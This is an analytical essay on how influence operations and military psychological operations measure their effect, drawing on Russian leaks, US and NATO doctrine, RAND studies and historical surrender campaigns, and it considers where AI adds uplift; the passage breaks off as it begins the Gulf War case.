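# How Militaries Measure Whether Influence Operations Work, and What That Means for AI Uplift

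## What an influence operation is and where it can fail

An influence operation is an organised effort, open or covert, to change what a chosen audience believes or does. Armies scatter leaflets over enemy positions, governments broadcast across borders, and contractors fill comment sections with posts under fake identities. Operators can nearly always say how much of this they did, but far fewer can say what changed as a result.

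The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a Russian public relations firm that works for the Kremlin. Journalists obtained thousands of its internal files in 2024, and *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) published the agency's own numbers. The SDA claimed that in the first four months of that year its bots posted 33.9 million comments and that it produced 39,899 "content units" for social media, including 4,641 videos and 2,516 memes and graphics. Managers worked to quotas. One project aimed at Germany and France called for 60 cartoons, 180 memes and 400 comments under articles. According to RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, the 39,899 figure also appears in a video presentation by the agency's head. The video was apparently meant for prospective partners, so at least some of the counting was salesmanship.

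The SDA did set itself targets for effect. It would call the German project a success if the far-right party Alternative for Germany polled at 20 percent, and it set the same bar in France for the National Rally. After far-right parties gained seats in the 2024 European Parliament elections, its staff declared "a serious success of the campaign in social networks". But parties gain seats for many reasons, and the agency was treating the election result as its own proof. (The same document conceded that a far-right win might not help Russia at all, and pointed to Giorgia Meloni's support for Ukraine.)

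Some evidence exists on what happened in between. The SDA was one of the organisations behind Doppelgänger, a campaign that steered social media users to fake copies of news sites such as *Der Spiegel*. Bavaria's domestic intelligence service, BayLfV, analysed two of the campaign's servers in *„Doppelgänger“ Interne Details zu russischer Desinformationskampagne*. Between May 2023 and July 2024 the operators created 7,983 items and sent readers to more than 700 websites. Over the 250 days for which click records survived, this activity drew 828,842 clicks, or about 3,300 a day across several countries. Even the popular items lost their audience within 24 hours. Monthly clicks peaked at just under 160,000 in January 2024, after which traffic from Facebook collapsed.

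Clicks on links and comments by bots measure different things, and the Bavarian analysts saw only part of the operation, so dividing one figure by the other would be misleading. A click also shows only that someone visited a page. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), a Lund University study of more than 3,000 of the leaked documents, concluded that observers had overestimated the campaign's impact.

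### Open, covert and military

The definition at the top is deliberately wide because influence work is not always foreign, dishonest or secret. The Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* takes a similarly broad view. Its case studies include the WhatsApp campaign of India's ruling party and the US government's effort to build public support for the Iraq war.

Covert operations are the narrower class in which the operator hides who it is or what it wants. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) draws roughly this line when describing the deceptive campaigns the company tries to find and remove. The difference matters for measurement as well as ethics, because an open broadcaster can survey its listeners under its own name, while a covert operator who asks people whether a fake newspaper changed their minds risks exposing the operation.

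Psychological operations (PSYOP) are military influence operations aimed at foreign audiences. The term had picked up unpleasant associations, and in December 2010 the US Secretary of Defense ordered the armed forces to replace it with "military information support operations" (MISO). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine manual, *Joint Publication 3-13.2* (2010), adopted the new name. The Pentagon switched back in December 2025 with the Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025). In documents from the fifteen years in between, MISO means PSYOP.

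That memo also gives the official definition of PSYOP, which is to convey selected information to foreign audiences to influence their emotions, motives and reasoning, and "ultimately the behavior of foreign governments, organizations, groups, and individuals". On this definition, the goal is to influence behaviour, so a leaflet that people read and agree with has not achieved its purpose if they do nothing different.

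### From message to act

A leaflet changes behaviour through a chain of events, and people drop out at every step. Someone makes a message, it reaches a person, and that person notices it, believes it, and then does something they would not otherwise have done.

As a hypothetical example of how quickly the audience can shrink, suppose a message reaches 100,000 people and 20% of them, or 20,000, notice it. If 2% of those people change their view, that leaves 400. If 10% of those 400 act on their new view, that leaves 40 people, or one in every 2,500 reached.

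The 40 could be a triumph or a waste, depending on who they are. Forty soldiers who walk away from a strongpoint may matter a great deal, while forty extra voters in a national election almost certainly do not. But an operator who reports "100,000 people reached" has reported the largest number in the chain and the one furthest from the purpose. The SDA's 33.9 million comments sit even further back, since a comment that nobody sees has not reached anyone. (Military doctrine calls such counts measures of performance, and keeps the term measures of effectiveness for changes in the audience.)

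The work of running the chain falls into three stages:

- **Production** is making the messages: text, images, video, and the personas who appear to be speaking.
- **Targeting** is choosing an audience and getting messages to it by a channel it trusts.
- **Evaluation** is finding out what changed.

The first stage is producing the message. Targeting determines how many people the message reaches and strongly affects how many notice and believe it, because people trust some sources more than others. How well the message is made also affects whether people believe it, so the stages overlap slightly.

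The shares multiply, so doubling any one of them raises the final count from 40 people to 80. Where to spend the next dollar therefore depends on how far each share can be raised in practice and at what cost. The binding constraint is the stage whose improvement would raise the final effect most, and gains at other stages add little.

Here are two ways of changing the invented example:

| Invented case | Reached | Notice | Change view | Act | People who act |
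|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 20% | 2% | 10% | 40 |
| Ten times the messages, same audience | 100,000 | 25% | 2% | 10% | 50 |
| Same messages, more receptive audience | 100,000 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 200 |

In the middle row, the operator produces ten times as much content for the people it was already reaching. A few more of them notice, and the operation gains ten more people. In the bottom row, the operator writes nothing new but finds an audience five times as likely to believe its content. Targeting is the binding constraint for this operator, and extra production is mostly wasted.

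Different numbers can give the opposite result. An operator with a single translator might publish only a few posts and reach 10,000 people in a country where millions would happily read them. With the same percentages, four people act. Ten times the posts might reach ten times the readers, and then 40 would act. Production was the constraint, and a machine that writes the target language fluently removes it. The constraint can therefore differ between operators, and it can change for a single operator once the original shortage is gone.

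AI uplift is the extra effect or output that an operator achieves with AI compared with the best it could do without it. Uplift in output and uplift in effect can differ greatly. In the middle row of the table, if AI wrote the additional messages, the uplift in output is tenfold and the uplift in effect is 25%. The baseline is also rarely zero, because operators usually have other ways to produce content. The SDA employed cartoonists, commenters and a bot-farm operator, and it would have produced thousands of items a month without a language model. An operator who replaces those people with software may save a lot of money without persuading any more readers.

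### Why evaluation is different

Better production or targeting can increase the current operation's effect on its audience, but evaluation cannot. Even a perfect survey, run after the leaflets have fallen, would leave the count at 40 people.

Measurement can change the next round. Suppose the operator has two versions of its message, one that changes the view of 2% of those who notice it and one that changes 4%. An operator who cannot tell which is better might split its effort evenly and get 60 people to act, while one who knows would use only the better version and get 80. Knowing therefore adds 20 people per round for as long as the difference lasts, and adds none if the two versions work equally well.

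*IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) builds this loop into a simulator of influence campaigns, with stages for planning, action on a platform, exposure, interpretation, measurement and adaptation. It can simulate a campaign on up to 100,000 people. The researchers configured how those people's beliefs change, so the results are weak evidence of how persuadable real people are. The useful part is the structure, in which measurement feeds adaptation and an operator who skips measurement repeats the same campaign.

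The effect is small and hard to distinguish from chance variation and the effects of other events. If 1% of the 100,000 people in the example would have done the desired thing anyway, the baseline, meaning the level of the behaviour before the operation began, is 1,000 people. Chance would move that number up or down by about 30. An operator who then counts 1,040 can't tell whether the operation produced the extra 40 or the week was slightly unusual, even if it knew the baseline exactly and nothing else happened in the meantime. In a war or an election, something else always happens. Attribution of effect means showing that the operation, and not one of those other things, caused the change.

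According to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), outside analysts usually cannot judge whether an influence operation succeeded because they do not know what it was trying to achieve. The operators know their goals, but they may not be able to tell whether they persuaded an audience that does not respond. The Information Professionals Association's *Twelve (Mis)Steps from Sober Assessments* quotes a 2011 assessment of a US State Department team that argued with people in Arabic online. Most of the intended audience read without replying, and the assessors admitted that they could not tell whether those readers were convinced.

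Operators do get plenty of the feedback that platforms supply for free. The Doppelgänger team ran its links through Keitaro, software that advertisers use to track their campaigns, and BayLfV found that the team watched the click statistics constantly. This limited evaluation would show which headlines people open, but not whether readers believed the page. A team that relies on clicks will get better at the early steps of the chain without learning whether the later ones succeed.

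### Where the chain does not fit

The chain assumes that an operation works by changing minds one at a time, but some operations have other aims. In an interview published as *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University described their research on Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that plants invented stories. They found that the campaign focused less on what people thought of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, than on whether they were talking about his supposed yachts and villas.

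One planted story claimed that Zelenskyy's wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had used the words "Zelenskyy" and "Cartier" together before, so the baseline was close to zero and nearly every later post with both words traced back to the story. Across 11 such stories, the planted story accounted for an average of about 8% of all conversation about Zelenskyy on X in the following week. Most operations can't be measured this cleanly. But the method measures talk, so it counts posts mocking the Cartier story along with posts from people who believe it. Linvill argues that talk can be enough, since politicians may mistake what people are discussing for what people think.

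The chain also treats everyone as equally important, but persuading one senator or newspaper editor can matter more than persuading many other people. The audience that matters most to a contractor may be its client. Pamment and Tsurtsumia found that the SDA turned Western countermeasures to its own advantage and strengthened its position. An agency that can show its client an alarmed foreign government can cite that alarm in its next funding proposal, regardless of how German voters reacted to the memes.

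An operation that aims to change the conversation still has to produce its message and get it seen and repeated, and someone still has to check whether that happened. The final link is different, and in the Storm-1516 case it is easier to count.

### Why the scarce stage matters now

Generative AI has made text, images and convincing personas easy to produce, and states have taken an interest. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) reported that the US military has looked into buying machine-learning tools for propaganda overseas. *Nätverket Holiday* (MPF, 2026), a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, described a partly AI-run network of about 1,200 accounts on X. The agency counted more than 50,000 posts and judges that a state bought the network from a company in East Asia. In September 2026, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel,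 Tan and Volz, 2026) reported that AI agents had handled every stage of some campaigns, from opening the fake accounts to coordinating what they posted, though the campaigns were crude.

These facts are mostly about production. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether those campaigns influence public opinion. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's intelligence committee, told Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, that AI tools also help foreign actors identify audiences and "figure out how to make their interference more effective". If he is right, AI also affects targeting and evaluation, and how much it adds depends on which stage was limiting operators.

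There are three rival explanations for what has limited influence operations. Operators may have been short of content, in which case cheap text and images remove the main limit. They may have had plenty of content but no way to reach people who would trust it. Or they may never have learned which of their efforts worked, and so could not improve.

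## How military doctrine says to measure effect

Choosing between those explanations requires finding out what the operations changed. American planners have detailed written instructions for doing this. The method is reasonable, and most of it would be familiar to anyone who has evaluated a public health campaign, though planners have not always followed it well in the field.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's PSYOP manual, revised in 2014, divides the work into seven phases: planning, target audience analysis, series development, product design, approval, dissemination and assessment. (A "series" is the full set of messages and actions for one audience and one desired behaviour.) Their companion manual, *Information Operations* (2012), breaks assessment into eight steps. Staff complete four of them before the first broadcast: they study the audience's surroundings, write assessment into the plan,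 decide who will collect the data, and record a baseline.

Suppose, for example, that insurgents are planting bombs along the roads of a rural district, and the PSYOP staff want villagers to report them to a telephone line.

### Choosing a behaviour and an audience

Planners begin with a psychological objective, a short statement of the change they want in a particular foreign group. *Intermediate Objectives and Incremental Behavior Change* (Courter, 2023), by an Army doctrine writer, quotes the definitions from a 2022 draft of the Army's PSYOP manual. Each objective needs at least two supporting objectives, each of which must be "a specific behavioral response". In the roadside bomb campaign, the objective might be that villagers cooperate more with the local security forces. One supporting objective might be that villagers call the telephone line when they see a suspected bomb, and another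 that they keep children off a road until a search team has cleared it.

The insistence on behaviour matters because staff can count calls. An objective such as "cooperate more" could mean many things, and staff might not notice the ambiguity until someone asked whether the campaign had succeeded.

In target audience analysis, staff assess whether messages can influence each candidate group and whether the group can do what the objective requires. Suppose the objective is for local people to report bombs by phone. Farmers find most of the bombs, but few own a phone, while lorry drivers all have phones but rarely stop. Shopkeepers may be the best audience, because they have phones and farmers already bring them news. The analysis should also identify why people might not call. Villagers may expect insurgents to punish callers, or may doubt that anyone will come. Under the joint PSYOP manual,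 staff update this analysis throughout the operation.

During product design, the staff try out draft messages on people from the audience to see whether they understand and accept the argument. Say 30 shopkeepers listen to a draft radio spot, and 11 of them conclude that a call will bring soldiers to the caller's door. The staff rewrite the spot to explain that callers need not give a name. After a chain of officers approves the series and a radio station broadcasts it, the staff post-test it by asking another group of shopkeepers the same questions. If 26 out of 30 now know that callers can stay anonymous, the message has probably got across, though neither test shows that anyone will call.

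### What the staff count

| Term | Meaning | In the telephone campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of performance (MOP) | What the operator did, and how much of the audience it reached | 540 radio spots broadcast; 45% of shopkeepers remember hearing one |
| Measure of effectiveness (MOE) | A change in the audience's behaviour or attitudes, compared with a baseline | Confirmed bomb reports per quarter |
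| Baseline | The level of that behaviour before the operation began | 60 confirmed reports in the previous quarter |
| Impact indicator | An observable sign that feeds into an MOE | Calls that give an exact location; callers who mention the radio spot |

Exposure belongs in the top row. For the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the MOP for any action is whether the audience saw or heard it, so a survey in which nearly half the shopkeepers remember the spot is still only evidence about delivery. (The boundary gets blurry in places. The same chapter also files the audience's interest in a message, and its responses to it, under performance.)

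An MOE has to meet stricter conditions. It should relate directly to the effect the commander wants, and it should have a baseline measured before the operation starts, a reporting deadline, staff, and funding. The Joint Chiefs describe the biggest barriers to assessment as "generally self-generated" and give as examples unmeasurable objectives, missing baselines, and plans that never assigned anyone to collect the data.

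Older joint doctrine defined an impact indicator as an observable event or change in behaviour that counts as evidence of an effect at a particular time. The 2014 revision of the PSYOP manual deleted the definition, but its assessment phase still relies on impact indicators. In practice, they are used to build measures of effectiveness (MOEs). One indicator can contribute to several MOEs, and a large operation needs dozens of indicators.

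Even a well-chosen MOE can mislead. If insurgents plant twice as many bombs, the number of reports will rise even though villagers are no more willing to call. A careful staff would add a second MOE, such as the share of known bombs that somebody reported before they exploded.

### Reading the result

Here is how the telephone campaign might turn out after three months. A report counts as confirmed when a search team finds a bomb or bomb parts at the reported location. The comparison district is a similar one nearby that had the telephone line but no campaign.

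| Invented figures, per quarter | Campaign district: before | Campaign district: during | Comparison district: before | Comparison district: during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed reports | 60 | 132 | 56 | 84 |
| Army patrols | 200 | 320 | 200 | 220 |
| Confirmed reports from villages where patrols stayed level | 20 | 34 | 20 | 28 |

Suppose the staff had set a target of 90 confirmed reports. They got 132, more than double the baseline, and if they looked no further, they would report a success.

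But reports also rose by half in the comparison district, where there was no campaign. Perhaps insurgents planted more bombs that season, or the harvest put more people on the roads. Subtracting that rise of 28 from the campaign district's rise of 72 leaves 44 additional reports. Chance alone would typically move a difference like this by about 18, so luck is an unlikely explanation for all of it. (That figure treats every report as independent, which is generous, since one bomb can prompt several calls.)

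Patrols are a more serious rival explanation. They rose by 60% in the campaign district and by only 10% in the comparison district. Patrols hand out the phone number and give villagers a reason to think someone will respond, so they could have produced the extra calls even without the radio campaign. This can be checked by looking only at villages where patrols stayed level. In those villages, reports rose by 14 in the campaign district and by 8 in the comparison district. That difference of 6 is smaller than the variation of about 10 that chance would typically produce.

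These villages made a third of the campaign district's reports at baseline, so if the campaign had caused all 44 extra reports and worked equally well everywhere, about 15 of them should have come from these villages. A result of 6, give or take 10, is compatible with both 15 and zero. The staff can say that reports rose more where the campaign ran and that the campaign may have caused some of the rise, but they can't say how much. A commander might reasonably keep the line open anyway, but would have learned almost nothing about whether to spend more on radio or on patrols.

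The staff could have measured the effect better by starting the broadcasts in half the villages, chosen at random, and in the rest three months later. The joint manual's assessment chapter mentions "a control set of conditions" as part of the baseline but gives no procedure for choosing a comparison group.

### A real telephone campaign, more or less

Something close to this experiment happened by accident in Garmser, a district of Helmand province in Afghanistan. In September 2010, US forces at a small outpost set up a radio station that broadcast news, warnings about roadside bombs, and messages encouraging cooperation with local security forces. Hills and distance left some settlements without a signal. *Information Operations Increase Civilian Security Cooperation* (Sonin and Wright, 2021) compared places that could receive the station with places that could not, before and after it went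 on air. It found large increases in tips from civilians and in the number of bombs that troops neutralised.

Much of the paper tests other explanations for the rise in tips. Patrols were again the obvious one, but the result held after controlling for combat on patrol, detentions and local aid projects. Chance also provided a natural test. The station's original mast was too short to carry the signal past the outpost's walls, and the military replaced it with a taller one at the end of October. Tips rose only after the replacement. Settlements just beyond the edge of the signal showed no effect.

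This is good evidence that a message can change dangerous behaviour in a hostile area. But it covers only one district and one transmitter, and two academics made the comparison a decade later. Even with detailed military records, they had to reconstruct the transmitter's range from archives and a description of the tower. Staff officers on a short tour would struggle to do the same during the campaign.

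### How much the manuals expect to prove

The joint manuals are inconsistent about whether assessment should establish cause. In the chapter on assessment, the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that measures exist partly "to establish a direct cause between the activity and the effect desired". A page later they recommend looking for correlations, because causes are hard to establish when the target is public opinion or human behaviour. They contrast this with bombs and shells, for which a military reference manual lists the predicted effect of a given munition on a given target. They also warn that one traffic accident involving a US service member could sour local opinion, however good the messaging.

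The caution is sensible, but it still lets staff report a correlation and leave readers to infer the cause. A case study in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's own PSYOP manual does this. In the summer of 2012, a five-person team in Guatemala helped produce five radio messages in support of an operation against drug smuggling. The case study credits the broadcasts with "positive effects" within weeks, including a shift in smuggling routes and less propaganda against the United States. It also mentions seizures of cash and several tons of cocaine. It gives no baseline and no comparison area. Law enforcement and military partners from several countries also took part in the operation, and their activity was presumably shifting smuggling routes regardless of the broadcasts.

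### RAND's advice

The Pentagon asked RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, how to assess its influence efforts better. Paul, Yeats and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing and Evaluating Department of Defense Efforts to Inform, Influence, and Persuade*, drew on more than 100 interviews with people in defence, marketing and academic evaluation. They noted that the department was spending over $250 million a year on these efforts and had trouble saying which ones worked.

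Their main tool is the logic model, a chart of how an effort is supposed to lead from inputs through activities and outputs to outcomes. For the telephone line, the inputs include airtime and operators who speak the local language, and the activities are recording spots and handing out cards. The outputs are the spots aired and the shopkeepers who heard them. The outcomes are things the audience does, such as reporting bombs.

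The chart is most useful when a campaign gets poor results. If no calls come in and the shopkeepers never heard the spots, the staff failed to deliver the programme and should fix that. If the shopkeepers heard the spots, understood them and still didn't call, the theory was wrong, and broadcasting more often will not help. The joint manual's 2014 update had added a similar idea, called "theory of change".

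In a follow-up under the same title, Paul (2017) worked through a fictional example in which military planners begin with the objective of denying a militant group safe havens and isolating it from the populace. They find that they haven't specified which havens, which people, how much isolation or by when. Later they notice that two of their "outcomes", more troops in the area and more action against the militants, are things their own side would be doing, so they move both to the outputs column. Confusing outputs with outcomes is an easy mistake, and it leads planners to record their own side's effort as an effect.

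The fictional campaign also has a tip line. Paul would have staff count the tips people call in, the tips the intelligence staff validate, and the validated tips that lead to an arrest or a seizure. Many calls but few validated tips would mean the publicity is working but the information is bad.

He also wants every objective to have a threshold and at least an implied description of failure. Aiming for 60% of residents to attend town meetings is pointless if 70% already go, and a staff without a baseline wouldn't know that. Staff should also look for signs of trouble as well as progress. On the telephone line, those might be hoax calls, threats against shopkeepers, or false reports meant to lure a search team into an ambush.

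All this takes a lot of work. Major Fnorky's two headline objectives grow into 22 objectives and subordinate objectives served by 16 tasks, not counting the list of what could go wrong. Paul recognises the problem and advises measuring only as precisely as a decision requires, with a yes or no for questions like whether the line is open. His example is fictional, so it can't show that staffs with such plans run better campaigns, only that a staff can build one.

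Paul and colleagues argue that a commander who only wants results can settle for correlation, and that proof of causation matters mainly for accountability to those who control the budget. This standard seems too loose. A commander in the invented district who credits the radio for the extra reports might send the patrols elsewhere, and could then lose most of the reports the patrols were producing.

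### The missing steps

Courter, who works in the Army office responsible for PSYOP doctrine, has a different complaint. He says planners identify an unwanted behaviour and the wanted one, often its opposite, then plan to move people from one to the other without listing the steps in between. Assessors then have little to look for until the whole change has happened or failed to happen.

He proposes intermediate psychological objectives, a sequence of observable behaviours that lead up to the supporting objective. Before people can vote they must register, and before that they need the motivation and freedom to do so. Insurgents might respect a ceasefire, then enter talks, then accept terms before rejoining society. Supporting objectives add up, so a campaign might reach its goal with four out of five. But each intermediate objective depends on the one before it, so if one fails the rest probably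 will too.

For the telephone line, shopkeepers might first keep the card with the number on it, then pass the number on to farmers, make a call, and call again after a search team has responded. A staff that counted only the final reports would see them rise from 60 to 62 and conclude that nothing was happening. By tracking every step, it might find that most shopkeepers had kept the card but almost none had called, which suggests fear or distrust more than ignorance.

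Courter's criticism is fair to PSYOP doctrine but somewhat unfair to joint doctrine as a whole. The information operations manual already tells planners to keep asking how one step is supposed to lead to the next, and its example tracks several points between arming local guards and a stable district. Courter notes that joint planning doctrine uses intermediate objectives, but he found that the PSYOP process did not adopt them.

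Courter's proposal also has drawbacks, since every extra step needs its own measure and people don't always change in the order a planner expects. Some villagers who ignored the radio for months will call the first time they see a bomb on the road to school. He also leaves open how much change counts as success, asking whether 5,001 surrenders out of 10,000 insurgents would be enough.

### New manuals and an old name

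In September 2022 the Joint Chiefs replaced the joint manual on information operations with Joint Publication 3-04, *Information in Joint Operations*, which drops the term "information operations" in favour of "operations in the information environment". More significantly, it broadens what counts as influence beyond the specialist tools the older manual concentrated on, such as broadcasts, deception and electronic warfare. Under the new manual, everything a force does carries information, and a patrol can change people's behaviour just as a leaflet can.

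This means that in the telephone example, the extra patrols count as part of the influence effort rather than as something that obscures the radio's effect, so the commander can fairly take credit for all 44 additional reports. But a broader effort also makes it harder to learn which part worked.

The Army rewrote its doctrine along similar lines in 2023 in a manual called *Information* (ADP 3-13). The 2022 draft of its PSYOP manual, which Courter cites, was marked as controlled information and kept out of general circulation, although he was free to quote the definitions. Anyone without access has only fragments of the Army's current procedure for assessing PSYOP.

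The name has changed more than the method. Army units took back the name "PSYOP" in 2017, but their operations were still called "MISO". Army Times' *The Army's psychological operations community is getting its name back* (2017) quoted a spokesman as saying that "PSYOP forces conduct MISO". The Department of War's December 2025 memo ended that split. It still allows "MISO" when officials quote existing statutes, and it set the end of the 2026 fiscal year as the target for completing the change.

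The Army has also merged its PSYOP soldiers and information operations officers into one branch, as Wasickanin (2026) describes in *The U.S. Army's Bold New Approach to Psychological Operations and Cognitive Warfare*. It called the branch Information Warfare for a while and then went back to Psychological Operations. The first class to go through the new training graduated in April 2026. Wasickanin, an Army public affairs officer giving his own views, writes that the course has moved away from messages to large populations and towards influencing an enemy commander's next decision in a major war.

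He does not mention measuring effect, and the new focus makes it harder. The baseline, the comparison group and the trend over time all require a large audience that acts repeatedly. In a district full of villagers, staff can count reports and compare them with another district's. An enemy general makes a particular decision once, and there is no second general in the same position to compare him with. If he holds back his reserves for a day, the cause could be a deception, a fuel shortage or poor sleep. Captured documents may show the cause after the war.

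### NATO, Russia and China

NATO's 2023 doctrine for information operations, AJP-10.1, has the same staff function analyse audiences, plan information activities and assess them. The audience analysis also feeds into the headquarters' assessment of the whole operation. In the American PSYOP process, by contrast, the basic unit of assessment is the series, a set of messages. NATO's arrangement should make it more likely that staff assessing a radio campaign notice that patrols had also increased, because they work from the same information as the rest of the headquarters. It probably does less to isolate the effect of a single set of messages.

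Little is publicly known about how the Russian and Chinese militaries measure effect. Military writers in both countries discuss psychological warfare at length, and Chinese strategists write about "cognitive domain operations", meaning efforts to shape how an opponent perceives events and makes decisions. But neither military is known to have openly published anything like the American manuals, which call for baselines and measures of effectiveness.

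Most of what outsiders know about Russian practice comes from leaks and seized servers, and it concerns contractors. One of them, the Social Design Agency, counted comments, which American doctrine would call a measure of performance. It also set polling targets, but nothing connected them to its own work. This evidence doesn't show whether Russian military intelligence evaluates its operations the same way or any better. No comparable public leak shows how a Chinese military unit judges its own results, so claims that Chinese operators have solved the measurement problem, or that they ignore it, are mostly guesswork.

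## Surrender campaigns, where results could be counted

Surrender is the influence effect that armies can count most easily. A soldier surrenders visibly, at a known time and place, and his captors can then ask him why. They already count prisoners in order to feed them, so measuring effectiveness takes little extra work. The same counts provide a baseline, which is the number of prisoners who came in each week before the leaflet drops began.

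The count still doesn't show how many surrenders the leaflets caused. Soldiers also surrender because they are hungry, surrounded or out of ammunition, and leaflet writers target soldiers in those conditions.

### The German army, 1944–45

In the classic study, *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II*, Shils and Janowitz (1948) asked why the German army fought on for so long after it had plainly lost. Both men had worked in the intelligence section of the Psychological Warfare Division, the branch of General Eisenhower's headquarters that wrote leaflets for German soldiers. They drew on front-line interrogations, longer interviews in the rear, opinion polls of prisoners, and captured documents.

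Their answer was the "primary group", a soldier's own squad or section. A man whose squad was intact and whose officers looked after him generally kept fighting, whatever he thought of the Nazi party. Propaganda attacking Hitler or Germany's war aims made little impression on him. Surrenders and desertions were most frequent in units that mixed Austrians, Czechs and Poles, who had weaker ties to one another. Other units broke only under extreme conditions. *Psychological Effects of U.S. Air Operations in Four Wars, 1941-1991* (Hosmer, 1996), a RAND study for the US Air Force, quotes their list of these conditions: hopeless tactical prospects, "devastating artillery and air bombardment", or a lack of food and medical care.

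This left the leaflet writers with the narrow job of telling soldiers whose squads were gone how to surrender without getting shot, since leaflets could not break up a squad.

*Some Psychological Lessons From Leaflet Propaganda in World War II* (1949), by Martin Herz, the division's chief leaflet writer, gives a good account of how his colleagues learned to judge whether a leaflet worked. They looked at how many prisoners carried the leaflet, what prisoners remembered of it, and how prisoners described their own surrender. They also asked what soldiers behind the German lines had been saying about it, watched for German propagandists attacking or copying it, and read captured reports on morale.

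One early leaflet showed life in prisoner-of-war camps in North America, with a camp orchestra and an officer in an overstuffed chair. Everything in it was true, but prisoners at Aversa in Italy refused to believe it when the team tested it on them, so the team threw out the entire shipment. Later leaflets were grimmer, describing captivity as no fun but better than death.

Prisoners are a biased sample of an enemy army, but at Aversa the bias made the test more convincing. These men already knew that the Allies treated prisoners well, and many said they would have surrendered earlier if they had known. If even they laughed at the leaflet, men still in the trenches were unlikely to believe it.

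Interviews also improved the safe-conduct pass, which promised good treatment to anyone who handed it over. By the sixth printing, the German text stood above the English, Eisenhower's name was printed because Germans could not recognise his signature, and the pass was red instead of green so that it showed up on the ground. Interviews like these can show which pass a soldier would notice and trust, but not how many more soldiers surrendered because it was red.

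Later historians have argued that Shils and Janowitz underestimated the importance of soldiers' beliefs. Fritz, drawing on the work of Omer Bartov, holds that German soldiers carried Nazi convictions into the war, especially in Russia. Prisoners had some reason to play down those convictions when talking to American interrogators. But a leaflet is no more likely to persuade a committed Nazi than a man loyal to his squad, so both accounts imply that appeals have little effect until something else has gone wrong for the soldier.

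### Chieu Hoi

In 1963 the South Vietnamese government, at American and British urging, began offering amnesty to Viet Cong who changed sides, in a programme called Chieu Hoi, usually translated as "Open Arms". Defectors, whom the Americans called "ralliers", spent 45 to 60 days at a reception centre, where they were interrogated, attended political lectures and could learn a trade. *The Chieu Hoi Program in South Vietnam, 1963-1971* (Koch, 1973), a RAND history, puts the total at more than 194,000 defectors. Koch had worked on the programme and relied largely on the records and recollections of those who ran it.

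The Americans promoted the offer with an enormous number of leaflets. The table lists leaflet figures that Hosmer took from military records alongside Koch's annual totals of defectors.

| Year | Leaflets over South Vietnam | Defectors | Leaflets per defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 1.4 billion | 20,242 | about 69,000 |
| 1967 | 5.8 billion | 27,178 | about 214,000 |
| 1968 | 7.7 billion | 18,171 | about 424,000 |

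Leaflets rose more than fivefold while defections fell by a tenth. The comparison is not entirely fair, because 1968 was the year of the Tet Offensive, a wave of communist attacks on South Vietnam's cities, and few people defect when they can't tell who is winning. Still, defections under the programme peaked at 47,023 in 1969, after the offensive had failed and the government had pushed into areas the Viet Cong used to control. Earlier defections also followed political events. About 1,700 people a month were defecting by May 1963, but fewer than 100 defected in November, when a coup brought down President Ngo Dinh Diem.

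American officials thought Chieu Hoi was the best value of any operation in Vietnam. Up to 1965 it cost about $14 per defector. For 1967, Koch gives $250 in one place and over $350 in another. The higher figure fits the budget better, because $9.9 million divided by 27,178 defectors is about $364. That figure covers processing, retraining and resettlement, so most of the spending on leaflets and aircraft was presumably counted elsewhere.

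The cost per defector also understates the cost of each defection the programme caused when some defectors would have left anyway. If half would have, the programme paid twice as much for each person it won over as the cost per defector implies. Many Viet Cong did go home without reporting to anyone, which suggests that a substantial number of defectors would have left without the programme.

RAND's *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale* (Carrier and Thomson, 1966) examined why people defected, using interviews and the personnel cards of more than a thousand people who had defected in 1965 and 1966. Most gave several reasons, nearly all personal: hardship, a family that needed money, fear of death, homesickness, or a wish to escape criticism and punishment. Surprisingly few said that military defeat had prompted their own decision, although many thought it had prompted other people's. Defectors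 told interviewers that they had seen the safe-conduct leaflet more than any other and that it was the most likely to bring people in. Herz might have predicted much the same, since the leaflet offered a way out to people who already had reasons to leave.

Most defectors were marginal to the communist war effort. Hosmer reports that of about 183,000 defectors up to May 1971, 171 held senior positions and 1,055 held middle-ranking ones. Only about 1,200 North Vietnamese soldiers had defected by then, while their army probably lost around 420,000 dead. Soldiers lived in three-man cells whose members watched one another, and the authorities in the North could cut the food rations of a defector's family. Most of the North Vietnamese who defected said they had not had the opportunity earlier.

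American advisers judged that only 8,000 to 10,000 of the first 16,000 or so defectors were genuine. Evidence of Viet Cong agents posing as defectors appeared in 1967, and signs of a coordinated effort followed in late 1970, but nobody produced an overall infiltration rate. Officials had annual targets to meet, and in 1969 they were still trying to correct inflated statistics. Interrogators also had to decide whether a man who surrendered after running out of ammunition was a defector or a prisoner, so the total depended partly on how they classified such cases.

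The programme also could not measure how many people went back to the Viet Cong or came in twice, because it had no effective system for following them after they left the centres. The police were setting up an automated system in late 1971. The best evidence of loyalty comes from Tet, when the Viet Cong attacked the reception centres. No defector is recorded as changing sides again during the attacks, and many fought to defend the centres.

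In November 1964, a psychological operations campaign planned in Saigon without the knowledge of local officials brought in some 4,000 Viet Cong in one province of the Mekong Delta. The province had no food, housing or medical care ready for them, and most left within a week. The official total for all of 1964 was 5,417, so either those 4,000 made up most of that total or many of them were never counted.

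### The Gulf War

In early 1991 the US-led coalition dropped about 29 million leaflets on Iraqi forces in and around Kuwait, 12.4 million of them explaining why and how to surrender. About 87,000 Iraqis gave themselves up. Afterwards, interviewers asked some 250 prisoners about the messages, and Hosmer reports what they found:

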